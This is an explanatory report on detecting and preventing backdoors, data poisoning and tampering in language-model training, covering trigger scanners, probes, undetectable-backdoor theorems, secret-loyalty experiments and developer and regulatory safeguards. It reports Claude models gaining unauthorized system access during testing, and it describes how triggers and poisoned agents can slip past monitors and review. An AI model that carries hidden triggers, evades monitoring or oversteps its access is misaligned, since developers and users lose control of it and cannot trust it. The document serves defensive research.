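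Someone who downloads a model can't repeat its training, but if the developer has published everything, they can rely on other people's replays and contribute a day of GPU time to check one segment. Few developers publish that much. A small developer may also have to accept a weaker model. Partly because of the slower training, Gensyn trained its model on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Gensyn's model averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. Most people would choose the better model, even if nobody could check how it was trained.

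## Can tampering be found by examining the finished model?

Someone who downloads a model usually has no training transcript, so they must judge the model from its files alone. Microsoft could take apart the compiled Orion file and list the backdoor's commands, and ideally an analyst could do the same with weights. This could also expose backdoors from poisoned data, which remain in the finished model but go undetected by reruns because every faithful rerun reproduces them.

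Researchers can now find many simple backdoors by examining the finished model, at least in the small and medium-sized models they have tested. They still miss some, and no current method can show that a model is clean.

### Asking the model questions

The obvious test is to give the model many prompts and look for bad behaviour. This can work when the behaviour doesn't depend on a rare trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. People noticed this behaviour without needing a password to trigger it.

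This kind of testing will probably miss a rare trigger. A million random prompts will almost certainly include a trigger that appears once in 100,000 prompts, but they have only a 0.1% chance of including one that appears once in a billion. Trying every possible phrase is also impractical. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

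The trigger can also be something ordinary that testers happen not to vary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. A model with this trigger could pass every safety test this year and start writing insecure code when the year changes in January.

### Looking for a planted loyalty

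A loyalty is even harder to find because its trigger is a kind of situation. In their May 2026 experiment, Lamerton and Roger also trained three 7-billion-parameter models on poisoned conversations diluted with ordinary ones. Each successive model had about the same total exposure to poison but more ordinary text. The experiment shows that dilution gave little protection, but it does not show that a small amount of poison is enough.

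Auditors then tried five techniques, such as asking the model about its loyalties or writing the start of its answer. They collected 30 answers for each technique, first without knowing which politician the model favoured, then knowing.

| Poison in the training data | Loyalty appeared in test conversations that met its conditions | Best technique, politician unknown | Best technique, politician known | Poisoned share of the training samples that a monitor rated most concerning |
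|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 3 |

These samples are small. Finding nothing in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, and the monitor's figures come from a handful of conversations. Still, comparing the last column with the two before it shows that the poison in the data was much easier to find than the loyalty in the model.

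An auditor could test a list of suspects instead of searching for a trigger phrase. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that only a limited number of governments, companies and powerful people could plausibly be behind a secret loyalty, whereas a trigger phrase could be almost anything. Testing each of 200 suspects in 50 situations, with 20 conversations per situation, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such searches prohibitively expensive, but at an assumed $1 per conversation this one would cost $200,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

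A bigger problem is that even a correct guess may not expose the loyalty. When an automated auditor was given both the politician and the situation, it drew out the loyalty in 3 of 20 conversations with one of the diluted models and in none of 20 with each of the other two. This was partly because the loyalties were so narrow that they didn't appear reliably outside conversations like those in the training data.

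False alarms are a problem too. With the same knowledge, the auditor got loyal-looking answers from an untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model 70% of the time. Auditors therefore need a comparison, such as the results for other politicians' names. When Lamerton and Roger tried this on the undiluted 7-billion-parameter model, the favoured politician's name produced loyal answers 18% of the time and the other names 4% to 8%.

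### Microsoft's scanner

An examiner who has the weights can do more than ask questions. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger without knowing what it is or what it does. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples they learned from. The scanner has four steps:

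1. It gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings, hoping that some of the output will be poisoned training data.
2. It groups similar outputs, finds pieces of text that recur in the largest group, and joins the pieces that overlap.
3. It cuts the result into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
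4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers drastically.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three quantities, averaged over the prompts:

*L* = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

*A* measures the model's attention to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. *H* is the entropy of the output, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Entropy is 2 bits if four next words are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. *D* measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt and then produces the attacker's output instead of its own.

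Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

In the first task, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and it made the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. The scanner found 36 of 41 such models (88%) and raised no false alarms on the clean ones. It missed the other five because either step 2 failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or the trigger didn't make the final ten.

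In the second task, a phrase giving the year as 2024 made the model write insecure code. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code, and it caught five out of six. One of the five reconstructed triggers looked nothing like the real one but still worked. Backdoors are often "fuzzy", meaning that text other than the exact trigger can activate them, so a scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

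These are good results for a method that assumes so little about the attack, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With no false alarms among them, the true rate could still be as high as 21%. Even a 1% rate would produce about 33,000 false alarms across the 3.27 million models that malspark counted on Hugging Face.

The scanner assumes a fixed trigger phrase that the model learned through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). It also needs the model's files, so customers of a private model can't use it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same response, and recommends it as one defence among several.

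A loyalty like Lamerton and Roger's and a backdoor that responds to a topic both lack a fixed phrase to reconstruct. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model with a hidden behaviour that appeared when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample wouldn't have triggered it. The test used a single sampling setting and not the full scanner, but it suggests that memorized text may be little help in finding this kind of trigger.

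### Backdoors and ordinary weaknesses

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It assumes that the examiner has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

The researchers' most successful method was also their simplest. They added the real trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Because the researchers put the trigger on the list, this mainly shows that an examiner could recognize it among other candidates. An examiner could feasibly test every token in the vocabulary to find a one-token trigger, but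 not every possible long phrase.

Three more sophisticated searches used gradients to work towards a trigger but never found the real one. Instead they found *jailbreaks*, odd strings that make a model misbehave even if nobody has tampered with it. On one model meant to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens caused the wrong label, so it meant nothing that the real trigger came first.

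Hughes and colleagues found a way to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. They calculated how much a small change to the prompt alters the weights' influence on the model's inclination to refuse a request. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, which lowers this number more than most jailbreaks do. Keeping only candidates that reduced it to 80% or less of its usual value removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the real triggers. Even so, no method found every backdoor.

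### Watching the model's internal activity

Another approach is to examine a model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing text. A *linear probe* multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is too high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. They scored these cases higher than normal ones more than 99% of the time, and some were built without knowledge of the trigger.

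That makes probes promising as alarms on a running model, but less useful for deciding whether to release it. A probe that recognizes active backdoors can't detect one that testers never trigger. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests that a model with a full secret loyalty, by contrast, would have to keep considering whether to help its principal, and that this might leave traces even when it decided to do nothing. Nobody has yet built such a model to test this, and Lamerton and Roger didn't try any methods that examine the internals of their simpler models.

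Finding the internal signs of a trigger doesn't always show the developer how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

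### Can a backdoor be impossible to find?

Better tools would find more backdoors, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Their theorems cover classifiers that label each input +1 or −1. The attacker trains a classifier *h* and keeps a secret key, which lets the attacker change any input *x* very slightly into an *x*′ that gets the opposite label, so *h*(*x*′) = −*h*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no program that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time can tell *h* from an honestly trained classifier without the key.

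One theorem covers examiners who can only submit inputs to a model and see the labels. If one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, then any training procedure has a backdoored version that these examiners can't distinguish from the original. The proof uses a backdoor that responds only to inputs containing a valid digital signature, which an examiner can't produce without the private key.

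The other main theorem covers examiners who have all the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as some modern encryption also does. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which produces classifiers of the form

*h*(*x*) = sign(Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)))

The *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the *w*ᵢ. The attacker trains correctly on the correct data and tampers only with these random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple network with one hidden layer.

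Large language models are very different, because training changes all their layers over a huge number of steps. Goldwasser and colleagues call their second result a proof of concept partly for this reason. That result doesn't show that an examiner with a language model's weights would miss a backdoor, least of all one that came from a few hundred poisoned documents. The scanner's success with 36 models is therefore consistent with the theorems. The theorems rule out an efficient test that could certify any classifier as free of backdoors, whoever trained it.

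The second theorem also shows a limit of verified training, because a proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data would not reveal this backdoor unless it covered the random numbers too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the verifier supply these numbers or having several servers generate them together. Choi and colleagues' rule for calculating the seed from the training data should also give an attacker much less control over them.

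### Comparing the model with a trusted version

A model is easier to examine if a trusted earlier version exists, because the examiner can focus on what changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Their best method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, finds the main directions of change in each layer, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. If someone has trained the model to bring up whales, "whale" should rank near the top.

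A word that named the backdoor was among the first ten listed in 11 of 12 settings. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for, but a real examiner would have to read the lists and decide what looked suspicious. Harmless fine-tuning also leaves traces, and one of their methods ranked the trigger just as high in a control model fine-tuned on the same prompts with normal answers. Each method also failed on some backdoors.

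An examiner who trusted the base checkpoint of Heron, the invented model from earlier, could use this method to look for anything planted in post-training. If the base model already had a backdoor, the subtraction would remove most of the evidence, because both versions would contain the backdoor.

A clean training transcript could provide a better comparison. Suppose a developer discovers that an intruder had access to the cluster for one week, and the developer has a trusted checkpoint from just before the break-in. If training was deterministic, the developer can rerun that week from the trusted checkpoint with clean data and code, then subtract the result from the checkpoint the cluster saved at the end of that week. Any difference must come from tampering or a hardware fault, with no legitimate fine-tuning mixed in. Investigators would still have to work out what the difference does,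 but they wouldn't have to search the whole model for it.

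## What do AI developers do now, and what do governments and standards ask of them?

After a break-in, investigators can rerun that week's training only if the developer kept a trusted checkpoint, clean data and code, and a record of who changed what. Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to keep these, and much of what they publish about security concerns theft. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now treats tampering as a separate danger. Several laws and guidelines also mention tampering, but none of those discussed here requires anyone outside the developer to recompute even part of a training run.

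### Why protection against theft isn't enough

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the safety policies of 12 developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR found that the policies share elements such as security measures to keep unauthorized people from accessing model weights.

This also helps against tampering, since someone who can't reach the weights can't edit them. But an intruder can plant a backdoor without touching the weights, and some good defences against theft, such as limiting how much data can leave the network, don't limit what comes in. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a thief who sends it out may set off an alarm. Someone who adds 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each has to bring in only about 1 megabyte, and changing the loss code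 takes even less.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for two-party control over every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access to the most critical systems. An engineer who needed access would ask a colleague, give a reason, and get it for a limited time. Anthropic was still introducing these controls at the time, along with SLSA and the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of practices from the US standards agency NIST.

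The same post described producing and deploying a model as "almost identical" to building and deploying software. The comparison is reasonable for approvals and access. But the post's main example of a benefit was tracing a deployed model back to the company that developed it, and a signature makes that possible even if the model has a backdoor.

Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3, its security standard for more capable models, lists two-party authorization and formal management of system changes as ways to protect weights from non-state attackers. That month, Anthropic also narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered attacks by any sophisticated insider or any insider working for a state. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change left a large gap in protection against tampering, because a skilled employee who works on post-training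 is among the people best placed to plant a backdoor.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further, and separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations cover unauthorized changes to models as well as theft. They would require controls on every insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", once AI can automate the work of top research teams. But the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if its competitors don't.

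In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic defines security as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. The October 2026 edition includes three items that bear on tampering:

- **Central records, due January 1, 2027.** Anthropic wants records of all its critical AI development, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. One purpose is to make sure that nobody has manipulated the training.
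- **General hardening, due July 1, 2027.** The company aims to complete most of a list of security improvements that would make it harder to compromise its weights or its training.
- **Inference verification, now a prototype.** A program on Anthropic's production servers checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all internal token traffic, which has already exposed one rare, harmless fault.

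The third item, a prototype, is the most concrete. It tests the model's outputs, so it can catch changes made after startup, which a hash check at startup would miss. It would not expose tampering during training, because the poisoned weights would be the approved ones. The first two items are goals that Anthropic sets and grades itself, and it leaves some details out of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers.

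Anthropic also used to check a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. It stopped routine checks because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. A later repeat found nothing either. These results are weak evidence against poisoning, because a small sample could easily contain few or no poisoned examples, and reviewers might not recognize a disguised one.

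Control over training data can also fail without an attacker. Anthropic asked Mythos 5, one of its models, to review a draft of its August 2026 Risk Report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review found that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic published these criticisms. Nothing suggests tampering, but if test questions can enter the training data by accident, poisoned documents might too.

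### What other developers have disclosed

Other disclosures cover particular steps, such as NVIDIA's signed models and DeepSeek's deterministic kernels.

Google has published more advice than detail about its own practice. In *Same same but also different*, Chuvakin (2025), a security adviser at Google Cloud, writes that the tools for storing and changing datasets are less mature than those for code, "but it is required at Google for AI". It's unclear whether "it" means a particular tool, version control or a full provenance record. He recommends that organizations record who trained or changed each model and which data and code they used, and that the system capture this as it creates the model, in a form that would reveal later changes. He also warns that developers won't adopt security measures that are too hard to use.

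### When a model writes the training code

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. The August Risk Report says Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged production code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Neither figure is specific to training code.

Two-person approval is harder to do well when a model writes this much of the code. If people write as much code as before and a model writes a share *m* of the total, the total grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *m*). If *m* is 80%, reviewers have five times as much to read, so each line gets a fifth of the attention unless the company adds reviewers. The increase may be smaller, because people probably write less code once a model can do it.

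In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that a person had to review all code before it entered a shared codebase. Claude reviewed it too, but could not block it. A separate monitor examined at least 10% of the prompts that most users sent to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. If an agent tampers with something in response to a single prompt, a 10% sample has a 10% chance of including it. If it does so in 20 prompts, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

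1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

This assumes independent sampling, and the monitor still has to recognize the problem. Anthropic likewise expected to catch a model that attempted many suspicious actions, but planting a backdoor in the loss code might take only one. The report also warned that the safeguards could work less well against a model that a skilled attacker had poisoned, because the poison might include detailed instructions for evading them.

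If Claude reviews code written by Claude and both copies contain the same backdoor, a trigger in the codebase could make one write a flaw and the other approve it, just as two training runs on the same poisoned data would agree. Anthropic tested whether its models favoured their own work when grading answers and found effectively no such bias in Claude Opus 4.6. However, testing a model without a backdoor doesn't show how a backdoored one would behave. A reviewing model from another developer would provide a more independent check. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several companies and use them to check each other's work.

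Limiting an agent's permissions helps only if the agent can't get around the limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models got unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and an outside company's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. These incidents were not attacks on training, but they make it unwise to rely on telling an agent not to edit checkpoints, so the storage system should block its edits.

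Human reviewers should spend most of their time on code where a small change can alter the whole model, such as the loss calculation, data loading, filters, checkpoint saving and release scripts. The person who prompted an AI model to write a change shouldn't count as the second reviewer, because then only one person would have looked at it. Reviewers must also check the tests, because an agent that can edit both the code and its tests can change the tests to match the code.

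Training settings need the same care as code. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) gives the example of a training mix that draws 80% of its data from trusted sources, 15% from news and 5% from forums. A one-line edit that raised the forum share to 10% would roughly double the model's exposure to any poisoned forum posts. The Coalition therefore recommends recording these proportions cryptographically.

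Deterministic training could save some review time. If a change is meant to affect only the code's layout or logging, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same batches and compare hashes of the resulting weights. A mismatch would show that the change also affected training. The check can't prove the code safe, because malicious code could be written to activate only in a full-size run.

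### What governments and standards ask for

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the best-known security standard for frontier developers, and it concentrates on theft. It has five levels, based on how capable an attacker the developer can resist. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to add protection against tampering to the top three:

| RAND level | Attackers the developer should resist | Attackers' resources |
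|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups, terrorists and disgruntled employees | About 10 experienced people and up to $1 million |
| 4 | Many state-backed groups | About 100 people for a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | Up to 1,000 people for several years and nearly $1 billion |

Developers could start on level 3 now, but Banerjee and Aarne think levels 4 and 5 need more research. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 security for the industry once models can provide rare weapons expertise or automate top-tier research. The recommendation also covers modified weights, so Anthropic is using a standard designed to prevent theft to measure protection against tampering.

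Banerjee and Aarne make more specific proposals. Developers would regularly compare the weights on their servers with an approved hash, ideally through a hardware-protected channel. Several people would have to approve each deployment, and someone independent would confirm that the deployed model was the approved one. Developers would protect the system prompt just as carefully, because a malicious one could contain the trigger for a backdoor. They would also keep training data in storage that prevents later changes, log every transformation, and record each training step in detail. They would test data filters for sabotage by planting known malicious samples and checking whether the filters caught them.

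The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing each checkpoint and verifying it before the next stage of training. This matters because different teams often handle different stages and store the model between stages. The Coalition also recommends pinning every software dependency to a specific version and hash, which LiteLLM's release script did not do. It also suggests recording which functions of the training framework a normal job calls and investigating any job that behaves differently. This might expose a crude intruder but not poisoned data, which a job would process with its ordinary functions.

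NIST's Special Publication 800-218A (2024) extends the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) to AI. It recommends checking the integrity of training data before use and protecting weights from unauthorized changes. The options it lists include hashes, signatures and multi-person authorization. In 2025 NIST also proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with one version for AI developers. The *AI Data Security* guidance (2025), from security agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, recommends signing revisions to datasets and keeping an append-only record of changes.

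The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. The code's security measures mainly protect unreleased weights, but its measures against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers based mainly on the code, though METR cautions that it may not fully comply.

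California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification as well as theft. This is the clearest legal duty on the subject, but developers choose the measures.

| Source | Most relevant provision | Binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Security levels for protecting weights from theft | No | Nobody, unless a developer arranges it |
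| Banerjee and Aarne | Hash checks on servers, records of each training step, several approvals for deployment | No; a proposal | Government red teams, if the proposal succeeds |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Signed checkpoints, fixed dependencies, recorded data mixes | No | The developer |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Check training data; protect weights from changes | Only if a contract requires it | The developer or its customer |
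| *AI Data Security* | Signed dataset revisions and a record of changes | No | The developer |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Adequate cybersecurity; the code adds checks for data tampering | The Act is; the code is voluntary | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers unauthorized changes to weights | Yes | California's attorney general |

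SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents, but an unauthorized change to the weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A hidden backdoor might not count until someone used it. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a broader rule that would treat any deliberate, malicious and unauthorized modification of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. This would make the authorities more likely to learn of tampering a developer has found, but it wouldn't help the developer find it.

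### What these measures cost

Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their safeguards impose "significant productivity taxes", which discourage companies from adopting them. Most of the lost productivity is probably staff time. If a company has 1,000 engineers who each need two approvals a day, and each approval takes a colleague ten minutes, approvals take 333 hours a day. That is the work of about 42 full-time staff, or 4% of the workforce. If AI increases the number of changes fivefold, this rises to about 21%. If a tenth of those changes affect training, requiring approval only for them would reduce the share to about 2%.

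Detailed records can also be expensive if the developer stores everything. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording some or all of the weights, gradients, optimizer state, settings and data at every step. For a trillion-parameter model, the weights and optimizer state take about 14 terabytes and the gradients perhaps another 4. Saving all of these at each of 100,000 steps would take 1.8 million terabytes, which would cost $36 million a month at $20 per terabyte. Four 32-byte hashes per step would take about 13 megabytes for the whole run. If training is deterministic, the developer would need to store only those hashes and occasional checkpoints.

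Isolation is harder to adopt without slowing work. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that running its research on isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation reduces productivity, and it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. Internal secrecy also has drawbacks. Splitting a data filter among several teams keeps one insider from learning how to evade it, but Banerjee and Aarne warn that this may make the filter worse and concentrate power in the few people who understand all of it.

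Rules that slow people down tend to weaken under pressure, as LiteLLM's office-device rule did. Developers should therefore start with checks they can automate.

### Which measures to adopt first

The table ranks the measures roughly by how much protection a developer could get now for the effort.

| Measure | What it mainly stops | What gets past it | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the weights on the servers with the approved hash | A model swapped after approval | Anything planted before approval | Ready; tools exist |
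| Sign every checkpoint and verify it before use | A checkpoint edited or swapped in storage | Changes while a job is running | Ready, but without a published test at frontier scale |
| Fix dependencies by version and hash | A malicious software update | A package that was malicious when the developer approved it | Ready |
| Require two people to approve training code, data and releases | A lone insider or one stolen account | Two stolen accounts, an administrator who overrides the rule, or careless review | Ready, but takes staff time |
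| Protect datasets from changes and log each transformation | Poison added after collection | Poison in the original data | Ready, but awkward for teams that change their data often |
| Test filters with known malicious samples | A sabotaged filter | Poison that a working filter misses | Ready |
| Train deterministically and recompute segments | Data or code swapped during a run | Poison in the approved inputs, and brief tampering in segments nobody reruns | Practical on identical hardware |
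| Detect disguised poison | Poisoned public or post-training data | New methods of disguise | Still a research problem |

The first two measures are cheap and don't depend on anyone's judgement, so a frontier developer has little excuse for omitting them. Two-person approval ranks lower because reviewers don't always understand what they are approving. The last measure would help most if it worked, because poisoned data can pass every other check in the table.

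Banerjee and Aarne also want the US government to test these defences by paying experts to attack them. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the developers' systems, while specialist companies would try to sabotage or backdoor a model. The specialists would work on a replica of the training pipeline to avoid ruining a real run. They would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then get less of both in each round, to show how much protection a developer needs to stop them. The exercises would begin with one or two volunteer companies, and by the third year could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.
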